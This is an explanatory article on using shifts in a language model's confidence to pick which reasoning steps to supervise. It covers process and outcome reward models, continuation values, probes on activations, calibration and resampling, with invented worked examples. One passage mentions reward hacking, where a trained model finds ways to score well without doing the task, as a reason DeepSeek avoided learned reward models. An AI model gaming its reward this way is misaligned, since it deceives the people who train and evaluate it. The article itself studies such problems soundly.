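# Using shifts in a model's confidence to decide which reasoning steps to supervise

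## What is process supervision, and what makes a reasoning step pivotal?

Process supervision means training or checking a language model on the individual steps of its reasoning, and not only on its final answer. This takes a lot of work because a person or another model has to judge every step, even though most steps in a long solution are routine. One way to reduce that work would be to track the model's confidence in an answer as the solution unfolds, and reserve close attention for the steps where that confidence rises or falls sharply. This idea draws on several papers, mostly from 2025 and 2026, in interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks), reward modeling, and reinforcement learning.

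A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On hard problems, current models usually write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they commit to an answer. Researchers divide the trace into steps, often at line breaks or sentence boundaries, and call the question plus everything up to a given step a prefix. Traces can be very long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty traces from a mid-sized reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, and the traces averaged 144.2 sentences. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for the larger DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition.

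### Judging the answer or judging the steps

Process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer matches the reference. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a score for the current step. An outcome reward model returns one score for the whole solution.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a model that learned from answer correctness and 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human-written solutions. But among problems with a correct final answer, the best model that learned directly from answer correctness had a faulty reasoning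 step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

About six months later, the gap showed up in final answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems, a stronger base model and far more human labels (the PRM800K dataset). They had reward models pick the best of many candidate solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM's pick was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The two training sets were not comparable, so the team repeated the comparison with small models and identical data, and process supervision again did better. Their explanation is that an outcome label on a wrong solution shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where it is.

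Outcome labels can also be misleading when the answer is correct, because the model may have reached it by bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often this happens on grade-school problems where a program can check the reasoning steps. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at a reasoning depth of 15 operations and 31.6% at a depth of 23.

### One reward for the whole trace

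Even so, the standard way to train reasoning models uses final answers alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the recipe. For each question the model writes 16 solutions, and a rule-based checker gives each a reward r_i for a correct answer, plus a smaller matter of formatting that can be left aside here. Each solution then receives an advantage:

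A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. Each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the same value applies to every token in the solution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) criticizes this for treating a pivotal deduction the same as stylistic filler. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) reports that nearly all methods of this family still work this way.

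DeepSeek's team did this deliberately because they had seen learned reward models, both outcome- and process-based, lead to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds ways to score well without doing the task. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds two more practical obstacles: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate one is correct.

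There is also a theoretical argument for outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the length of the trace. But those factors could be large. For a trace of 144 steps, even a quadratic factor exceeds 20,000, so step feedback could still save a great deal of data in practice. The empirical evidence is mixed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs often beat outcome models at choosing between finished solutions, but that their advantage is much less clear when they supply the reward during training.

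Everyone agrees that a single reward carries little information about its causes. Working out which actions earned a delayed reward is called the credit assignment problem, a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPRM* that a successful trace gives the same credit to the transformation that solves the problem, a harmless restatement and a detour that led nowhere. According to Zhang, uniform credit works tolerably on short traces but gets worse as they lengthen.

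In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for sharp rises in the chance of success within short stretches of correct traces. Across six models on competition problems, between 36% and 62% of the traces had one. They take this as a sign that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. That seems a fair reading for those traces, but a large share of correct traces had no such rise, and in those, credit may be spread over many steps.

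### Continuation value

To say how much a step contributed, one needs a measure of how well things stood before and after it. Stop the model after step t and let it continue from that prefix many times, sampling afresh each time. Each continuation to a final answer is a rollout. The continuation value is the probability that a rollout ends in the correct answer:

V_t = P(final answer is correct | question, steps 1 to t)

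The usual estimate of V_t is the fraction of correct answers among N rollouts that continue from step t. Bachmann and colleagues, who call V_t "potential", use 128 rollouts. The contribution of step t is then V_t − V_(t−1).

This definition has two attractive properties. First, the contributions add up to 1 − V_0 in a correct trace and −V_0 in a wrong one, because V_0 is the model's chance of success before it writes anything, and the value is 1 or 0 once it has written the answer. Second, a step the model would nearly always write contributes close to nothing, because V_(t−1) is already an average over all the steps the model might write next. Such a step may still be indispensable, as in Bachmann and colleagues' example of a long multiplication that the model reliably gets right but cannot skip.

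Several lines of work arrive at the same difference, V_t − V_(t−1). *Rewarding Progress* (2024) calls it "progress" and proposes it as the right reward for a step, with a second model doing the rollouts. In reinforcement learning it is the advantage of a single action, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. Bao and colleagues start from the Shapley value, a game theory rule that divides a joint payoff among participants by their marginal contributions, and show that it reduces to this difference when the steps can only come in one order. They don't use it, because it needs an accurate value for every prefix and errors in those estimates carry forward to later steps.

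In this example, a model makes one sign error while solving 3(x − 2) − 2(x − 5) = 10, whose answer is x = 6. The continuation values are invented and start from V_0 = 0.80.

| Step | Text | Valid given the steps before it? | V_t | V_t − V_(t−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand both brackets, then collect terms. | Yes | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3(x − 2) = 3x − 6 | Yes | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −2(x − 5) = −2x − 10 | No, it should be −2x + 10 | 0.15 | −0.67 |
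| 4 | So x − 16 = 10. | Yes | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 5 | So x = 26. | Yes | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The contributions sum to −0.80, as they must. Reinforcement learning on the final answer would penalise all five steps equally, including the two good ones, whereas the differences attribute most of the drop to step 3. V_3 is above zero because some rollouts would still correct the error, and the small drops at steps 4 and 5 occur as the chance of correcting it falls to zero.

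### What it means for a step to matter

In the example, the invalid step is also the one that makes the solution fail, which is a little misleading. A step can matter because it is locally valid or invalid, because it changes the chance of success, or because it changes which answer the model gives, and a step can easily matter in one of these ways but not the others.

A step is locally valid if it is correct given what precedes it, whatever happens afterwards. Steps 4 and 5 meet that standard, but most human labelling schemes would not mark them as correct. Uesato and colleagues treated everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the correctness of an individual step is not well defined once an error has entered, so they label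 prefixes instead. All these conventions agree on step 3 but differ on how to treat the steps after it.

A step's effect on success depends on the model that continues from it. If a better model took over after step 3 and always checked its signs, V_3 might be 0.79, and an obvious error would barely lower the value. *Athena* (2025), which presents a PRM for problems with images, used a reasoning model for the rollouts, and more than 98% of steps were labeled "correct" because the model usually recovered from wrong steps and reached the right answer. For such models, a high continuation value is weak evidence that a step is sound.

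A step can also be pivotal without being a mistake. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply raise or lower the probability of success. Many of them were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides by the denominators separately or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to finish correctly after cross-multiplying.

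Even when a solution contains an error, the chance of success may drop at a different point. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, follow a competition solution in which the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. The arithmetic error was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself, and the chance of success recovered to 0.80. Of the 358 traces in which they found at least one steep drop, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. So a steep drop shows that the chance of success changed at that point, but not that the solution was lost there or that the model had written anything false.

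Finally, a step can change the answer without changing the chance of success. Suppose step 4 had contained a second slip and read x − 14 = 10. Most rollouts would now end at 24 and not at 26. Both are wrong, V_4 hardly moves, and yet the step has plainly changed the outcome. To capture this, Bogdan and colleagues compare the whole distribution of final answers with and without a step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

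D = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the probability of final answer a without the step, and q(a) is its probability with the step. D is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. V_t is the probability of the correct answer, so any change in V_t means the distribution has changed, but the distribution can change while V_t stays the same. D is also practical because computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

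A pivotal step is one that substantially changes either the continuation value or the distribution of final answers. A step can be pivotal whether or not it is locally valid, so looking for pivotal steps in a trace is different from looking for false statements, even if the two searches often find the same step.

### The proposal

Rollouts are the direct way to find pivotal steps, but they take a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues ran 64 rollouts at each token they tested, which took 4,047 hours of high-end GPU time for 230 problems and seven models. Running rollouts for each step instead of each token would take considerably less compute, but it would still require dozens of extra solutions for each step of each trace.

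The proposal is to replace the rollouts with a measure of the model's confidence. After each step t, the method records c_t, the model's confidence in some stated answer, using either its output probabilities or a small classifier (a probe) that reads its internal activations. These values form a confidence trajectory. The method then computes the confidence shift c_t − c_(t−1) at every step, selects the steps where the shift is large in either direction, and applies the human labels, the rollouts or the reward there.

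What a shift in confidence means depends on which answer the confidence is in. Confidence in the correct answer is a stand-in for V_t, but measuring it requires a reference answer, so it is available mainly during training. Confidence in whichever answer the model currently favours needs no reference, but it more closely tracks which answer the model will give. It can rise steeply while the model reasons its way to the wrong answer, x = 26.

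One use of confidence shifts is to alert an overseer, human or automatic, who cannot read every trace in full. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares a probe's confidence with the visible turning points in a trace, such as backtracking and sudden realisations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on a broad multiple-choice test, the probe's confidence in the model's final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. An alarm based on shifts would almost never go off in those traces. That is fine if the reasoning in them doesn't affect the answer, but the alarm would probably miss any in which the model was confidently wrong from the start.

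Confidence shifts can also guide the choice of which steps to label. *AutoPSV* (2024), an early related method, uses the shifts to produce the labels themselves. It trains a verifier on final answers, so that the verifier's score after each step estimates the chance of eventual success. It then computes the relative change in score from one step to the next and uses a threshold on that change to locate the first error. This treats a fall in expected success as proof that a step is invalid, which the distinctions above don't support. Using the fall only to decide where a person should look assumes less, and a mistake wastes some labelling effort rather than producing a wrong label.

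The most ambitious use of confidence shifts is as a reward. *PACR* (2025) rewards reasoning during which the model's confidence in the correct answer rises. In one solution it presents as support, confidence spikes at the step that introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients and are the key to the problem. The method is attractive because it provides dense feedback without human labels or rollouts at each step. But unlike using the shifts to alert an overseer, rewarding them changes the model, and with it the relation between confidence and success that made the shifts useful.

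## How is a model's confidence measured partway through its reasoning?

Depending on the method, the reading c_t measures the model's confidence in the answer it is heading towards, in the correct answer, in the next word, or in the soundness of the latest step. All the methods use numbers that the model computes as it runs. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. From the last layer's activations, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

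### Making the model answer early

The most direct method is forced answering: cut the trace after step t, make the model answer at once, and see how its probability is spread over the possible answers. *Reasoning Theater* does this for multiple-choice questions with four options. The team appended a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer field, so that the next token would usually be a letter. The confidence in option a is a softmax over the logits z of the four letters:

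c_t(a) = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D))

This is confidence in the answer the model would give if it stopped now. It costs a few extra tokens per step, whereas a single rollout costs the whole rest of a solution. The researcher must be able to insert text into the model's own turn and see the probabilities of at least the likeliest next tokens. (The team used a letter's logit if the letter was among the top 20.)

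The answer a model would give now can differ greatly from the one it would reach with more work. In the earlier long multiplication example, the continuation value is close to 1 throughout, but a model that has to answer halfway can only guess. Its forced confidence in the right product therefore rises steeply as it works, which can make routine steps look pivotal.

The interruption can also distort the measurement, because models rarely have to stop mid-thought in normal use. *Reasoning Theater* suggests this may be why forced answering predicted the final answer less well than a probe did in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Near the end of a trace, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), answer probabilities can saturate after long reasoning, leaving little difference between answers. For two of its datasets, the paper therefore measures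 confidence 95% of the way through the trace.

### Confidence in the correct answer

If the correct answer is known, a similar interruption can measure how likely the model is to give it. *PACR* appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is", supplies the reference answer token by token (y_1 to y_L), and adds up the log-probabilities:

c_t = Σ_l log P(y_l | question, steps 1 to t, appended phrase, y_1 to y_(l−1))

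Each measurement of the probability a model gives the reference answer takes one short pass over that answer, because the model doesn't have to write anything. This method works for numbers and formulas as well as for multiple choice, but it needs the model's probabilities for text that someone else supplies. It also measures only one exact string, so if the reference is 1/2, any probability the model puts on 0.5 doesn't count.

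A change in log-probability reflects the relative change in probability, so it can be large while the answer is still very unlikely. In *PACR*'s example with Vieta's formulas, the key step raised the log-probability by 4.83, which is about a 125-fold increase in probability. If the model had to answer at that point, an increase of that size from 0.004 to 0.5 would give it an even chance of producing the answer, but one from 0.00001 to 0.00125 would hardly matter.

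### Confidence in the next word

The cheapest readings use only the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Let p_j be the probability of token j in a vocabulary of M tokens. Two common measures are:

entropy = −Σ_j p_j · log p_j

self-certainty = −(1/M) · Σ_j log(M · p_j)

Entropy is low when the model is sure of the next token. Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, grows as the distribution moves away from one in which every token is equally likely. Both cost almost nothing, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but they need the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses a lighter version, known as DeepConf, which needs only the k likeliest tokens:

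token confidence = −(1/k) · Σ_j log p_j

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider these measures alongside two others, the gap between the two most likely tokens and the log-probability of the token the model wrote. Only the last of these depends on which token the model sampled.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and gives each of the next eighteen a probability of one in a hundred million. With k = 20, its token confidence is 16.6. If it instead gives one token 97% and spreads the other 3% evenly over nineteen more, its token confidence falls to 6.1, even though the next token is much more predictable. Entropy, which is lower when the model is more confident, falls from 0.69 in the first case to 0.22 in the second. Token confidence and self-certainty give equal weight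 to every token they count, so they depend heavily on how small the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

A bigger limitation is that the next word often has little to do with the answer. A model may split its probability between "So" and "Thus" when the choice doesn't matter, and it may copy a wrong number with complete certainty. Averaging over many tokens removes some of this noise. DeepConf averages over overlapping spans and takes the lowest average, on the view that sharp drops in confidence around words like "wait" and "however" signal problems in the reasoning. The result then depends on the span's length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points out that a trace shorter than the span has only one average, so its lowest score is its mean.

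### Reading the answer from activations

A probe uses the model's activations instead of its output. A linear probe takes the activation vector h_t at a single token and computes

c_t = softmax(W · h_t + b)

Training adjusts W and b until the output matches the labels on a set of example traces. After that, the probe takes very little compute to run and doesn't interrupt the model. But it needs access to the model's activations, and a separate probe has to be trained for each new model.

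Linear probes on single tokens have been poor at predicting the answer partway through the reasoning. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a blog post, describes probes for the correct answer on Google's Gemma-3 27B, using 500 two-option questions and reasoning that averaged 260 tokens. When the model only had to choose an option, the probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model mostly works out its answer at the very end. In *Reasoning Theater*, linear probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, when chance was about 28%.

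An attention-pooling probe scored 88.0% in the same test. It takes in every token so far and learns which ones to weight heavily. In a simple form:

α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

c_t = softmax(W · Σ_i α_i · h_i + b)

Here α_i is the weight on token i, and training sets the vector q along with W and b. The team trained the probe on traces cut at random points so that it would work anywhere in a trace. The probe's success suggests that information about the answer is present at scattered tokens rather than at every token. If so, a flat trajectory from a linear probe is weak evidence that the model is undecided.

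A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of measuring the model's confidence. This probe is a weighted average followed by one linear layer, so it has little capacity to reason. The team also trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored at chance, but this is weak evidence because no probe could learn anything from random labels that would help on new questions.

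A probe's labels determine what its confidence is about. *Reasoning Theater* used the answers the model eventually gave as labels, right or wrong, so its probe measures confidence about which answer the model will give when it finishes.

### Reading correctness from activations

Other probes learn whether the model is right. In an influential early example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, exploited the fact that reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. They split each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". A second model found the intermediate answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference. The probe then learned to predict the verdict from the last-layer activations e_i at the end of the chunk:

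p_i = σ( ReLU(e_i · W_1 + b_1) · W_2 + b_2 )

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In many cases a plain linear probe did about as well. The probe measures confidence that the answer the model has just reached is correct, and once trained, it needs no reference answer.

Researchers often measure how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Using the probe to stop the model once p_i passed 0.85 cut the tokens on MATH by about 24%, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. The activations also held some information about an answer before the model had written it,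 though the predictions improved again just before the answer appeared.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, trained a similar probe to predict whether the whole trace would end in a correct answer. Their method, STEP, reads the activations at the end of each step and labels every step in a trace 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. These labels suit an estimate of V_t well, because among prefixes that the probe scores the same, the share that end correctly is their average continuation value. They would be seriously flawed for judging individual steps, since a sound step in a failed trace counts as bad. Of all the readings here, this one comes closest to what rollouts measure, though the scores aren't literal probabilities because the team balanced and reweighted the training data.

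STEP uses its scores to drop weak traces while a model writes 64 solutions in parallel. Compared with finishing all 64 and taking a majority vote, it cut waiting time by 45% to 70% on average and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. Much of the speedup comes from dropping traces exactly when the GPU's memory fills up. Liang and colleagues average the scores over all steps so far, partly because scores for single steps vary so much. A confidence shift instead subtracts one noisy reading from another, so it is usually noisier than either reading unless their errors rise and fall together.

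### Reading the soundness of a step

A probe can also learn from labels on individual steps. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) gave models the same prefix followed by either a true or a false next step. Probes on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. The researchers combined the best heads into one confidence score, but they checked that score against actual accuracy only for final answers, so its reliability on intermediate steps is less certain.

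*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. Its probe is a small neural network with under 10 million parameters. For each token in a step, the probe takes either the activations from every layer or attention weights combined with top logits. It processes these inputs, averages them over the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

Language models produced the training labels. The team took 10,800 problems from PRM800K, had the target model write three solutions to each, and asked a judge that could see the reference answer to mark every step. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and the target model itself in the other. An earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning with Confidence* (2025), compared DeepSeek-R1's verdicts with human labels and found that they agreed on 95% of about 17,000 PRM800K steps, but on only 87% of 193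 steps from formal-style proofs.

The main test measured how well each method found incorrect steps in mathematics, planning and general-knowledge problems. The comparison included PRMs of up to 8 billion parameters, about 810 times the size of the probe. Methods were scored by PR-AUC, which is higher when a method finds many of the wrong steps with few false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong. The table gives the best result of each kind.

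| Model that wrote the steps | Maths: ReProbe | Maths: best PRM | Planning and knowledge: ReProbe | Planning and knowledge: best PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Phi-4 | 0.300 | 0.373 | 0.538 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.631 | 0.748 | 0.558 | 0.532 |

The PRMs were usually better at mathematics, the subject most of them were trained on, and the probe was better elsewhere, though sometimes by very little. These results are impressive for such a small probe. But on the largest model, the closest to current practice, the best PRM was clearly ahead in mathematics and also ahead overall. The probe also did worse than the best PRM when Ni and colleagues used it to choose among finished solutions from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode.

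For Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on the model's own step labels scored 0.604 overall, compared with 0.582 for the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels. DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the test steps, so this result doesn't support the concern that the probe simply learned DeepSeek-R1's labeling patterns.

In the same test, next-word confidence revealed little about whether the reasoning was sound. For Qwen3-8B, self-certainty scored 0.309 overall, compared with 0.278 for random guessing. If activations do contain a signal about whether a step is correct, extracting it requires training on labelled steps.

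### Four readings of one trace

The earlier example of 3(x − 2) − 2(x − 5) = 10 shows how much confidence readings can differ. The correct answer is 6, but the model makes a sign error at step 3 and ends at 26. All the numbers are invented.

| After step | Forced-answer probability of 26 | Log-probability of 6 | Average next-token entropy in the step | Probe's probability that the step is sound |
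|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 0.05 | −1.20 | – | – |
| 1 (plan) | 0.05 | −1.20 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 2 (first bracket) | 0.05 | −1.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 (sign error) | 0.45 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 (collect terms) | 0.90 | −3.91 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 5 (x = 26) | 0.99 | −6.91 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

At step 3, confidence in 26 rises, confidence in 6 falls, entropy barely changes, and the soundness score drops. Each measure would pick a different step as the most important. Confidence in 26 rises most at step 4, when the wrong answer becomes easy to reach. The log-probability of 6 falls most at step 5, although by then the model is already very unlikely to reach that answer. Entropy is highest at step 1, where the model could start in several equally good ways. Only the soundness score identifies step 3, where the error occurs. But the score also rises by 0.55 at step 4 simply because that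 step is sound, so its level is more useful than its shift.

Which step shows the largest fall in confidence also depends on the scale. As plain probabilities, the readings for 6 go from 0.35 before the error to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001, so the largest fall is at step 3, which agrees with the continuation values. On a logarithmic scale, the largest fall is at step 5.

### Calibration

A confidence reading is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right: among answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the readings into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

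ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of readings in bin b and N is the total number of readings. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and 70 are correct, the error is 0.2. When a probe predicts which answer the model *will* give, its reading counts as "correct" if the model gives that answer, whether or not the answer is right. A perfectly calibrated probe of this kind can therefore assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

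A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a small set of AIME problems, a probe trained on logic puzzles separated right from wrong answers about as well as one trained on AIME problems, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But its ECE was 0.31, against 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe, so a threshold of 0.85 would not have corresponded to the same accuracy for both probes.

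One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen to minimise the error on held-out data. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses this method for models that answer without a reasoning trace. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, but it can change which *shift* is largest because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is larger than one from 0.90 to 0.98 in probability, but in log-odds the second is about four times as large as the first. Anyone who selects steps by the size of the shift therefore has to choose a scale, and no scale is obviously right.

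Bias in the confidence readings creates false shifts only if it changes along the trace, because a constant bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. There is some evidence that the bias does change. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that, in models built on one 7-billion-parameter base, the reliability of confidence depends on the position in the trace and the type of training. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that allowing small models more reasoning on trick questions can raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. Measured confidence in such a model could drift upwards while its chance of answering correctly stayed the same.

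### Where one step ends and the next begins

The size of a shift depends on where the steps end, and there is no standard rule for dividing reasoning into steps. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. *PACR* starts a new step at each line break or sentence end and merges fragments of fewer than five tokens. *Reasoning Theater* and STEP split at blank lines. Zhang and colleagues divide the reasoning into chunks, which give only about seven confidence readings per trace for one model on MATH.

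Suppose a model's confidence is 0.40 at the start of a paragraph, rises to 0.75 after one sentence and falls to 0.45 after the next. If each sentence is a step, the shifts are +0.35 and −0.30. If the whole paragraph is one step, the shift is +0.05. In a second paragraph, confidence rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.70 over six sentences, so each sentence adds only 0.05 but the paragraph adds 0.30. *Reasoning Theater* defines a shift using a threshold of 0.20. At that threshold, sentence steps would flag only the first paragraph, and paragraph steps would flag only the second.

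The measurement also depends on which token it is taken from. Ni and colleagues tested which token in each step most influenced their probe's score. In about 40% of steps it was the last one, and it was often the full stop. A reading from the middle of a sentence could therefore miss information that becomes available a few tokens later.

### Who can take these readings

Probes need a model's activations, which exist only on the machines that run the model. Anyone with enough hardware can record them for an open model. Users of a closed model can only send and receive text, so in practice only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can train or run a probe on it. Outsiders also can't use a probe trained on an open model instead, because, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, a probe depends on the internal states of the model it was trained on.

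Output probabilities are sometimes easier to get. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* includes log-probability readings from Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model. But self-certainty needs the full distribution, so a list of the top few tokens isn't enough. Forced answering needs the original trace and a way to cut it short, which users don't have if the company shows them only a summary of the reasoning. An outsider could still run the visible text through an open model and record that model's confidence, but this would be closer to what a PRM provides than to a reading of the original model.

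## How does resampling show which steps changed the outcome?

Resampling measures a step's effect directly by having the model continue many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then comparing the outcomes. Unlike forced answering, it lets the model finish its reasoning each time, and it needs neither human labels nor access to activations. Researchers therefore use it as the standard for judging signals that take less compute, including shifts in confidence. But the estimates are noisy, analyzing one trace can take tens of millions of tokens, and different versions of the method can identify different steps as important.

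### How many rollouts it takes

An estimate of V_t from N rollouts has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of √(V_t(1 − V_t)/N). A step's contribution is the difference between two such estimates, so it carries the noise of both:

SE(V_t − V_(t−1)) = √( [V_t(1 − V_t) + V_(t−1)(1 − V_(t−1))] / N )

The noise is worst when V is near 0.5, where the standard error of the difference is 0.25 with 8 rollouts from each prefix, 0.09 with 64 and 0.07 with 100. Reducing it to 0.025 would take 800 rollouts from each prefix, because halving the error takes four times as many.

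Suppose the chance of success, V, stays at exactly 0.5 through a whole trace of 144 sentences, so that no sentence changes it. With 8 rollouts per prefix, sampling noise would still make about 11 sentences appear to change it by 0.5 or more. Anyone who searched for the largest shifts and tested a confidence signal against them would be testing it against that noise.

### Following the outcome token by token

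Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token of a response. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from a base path in which the model always writes its likeliest next token. At each position t, they take every candidate token with a probability of at least 5% and sample 30 continuations from it. A second model extracts the final answers. This gives a distribution of answers o_(t,w) for each candidate w, and weighting the candidates by their probabilities gives the distribution for the position:

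o_t = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · o_(t,w)

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth as part of a longer question. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and after that nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

To find such points automatically, the team reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start, and fitted a Bayesian change-point model to the resulting curve. This model splits the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how likely a break is at each token. The share of responses with at least one break ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, with 27% on grade-school mathematics. Some breaks fell on tokens that look trivial, such as an opening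 bracket. The method can also miss changes, because two different distributions can be equally far from the starting one, so the curve can stay flat while the language model switches between wrong answers.

An outcome can also depend on a token the model could have sampled but didn't. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would finish a response without sampling any alternative token that would sharply change the distribution of answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Even if each such alternative is unlikely, the model has many chances to sample one over the course of a response.

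Thirty samples per candidate leave a lot of noise in these curves. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 samples per candidate for 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 for two questions, with models of 8 billion parameters. As the number of samples (N) increased, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, and the noise shrank in proportion to 1/√N, as theory predicts. Most of the small ups and downs in a low-sample curve are therefore due to chance rather than to steps with small effects. Each continuation in these tests was at most 1,536 tokens, so long traces may behave differently.

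If most of the curve is flat, neighbouring positions can share data. The *Forking Fast* estimator searches for change points, then pools the answer counts from nearby positions in the same segment. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this smoothing improved accuracy as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples, but nearly all of the gain came from the flat stretches. At the largest forks, which matter most for deciding what to supervise, smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

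### Telling a real drop from bad luck

Ko and colleagues built an allowance for noise into their definition of a "cliff token". With 64 rollouts at each token, a drop counts only if it exceeds a fixed 0.1 plus a margin for chance:

V_(t−1) − V_t > 0.1 + 1.645 · SE

The factor 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. In the competition problem described earlier, the drop from 0.69 to 0.34 has a standard error of 0.083 and is well above the threshold of 0.24. Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the number of cliff tokens across the whole study from 709 to 202.

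The test checks one token at a time, and a trace has hundreds or thousands of tokens. When V is 0.5, a token with no effect will pass the test about three times in a thousand.

A simple argument suggests that many of the 709 are false alarms of this kind. V_(t−1) already averages over everything the model might write next. If the token it did write had probability p, and V_other is the average value after the alternatives, then

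V_(t−1) − V_t = (1 − p) · (V_other − V_t)

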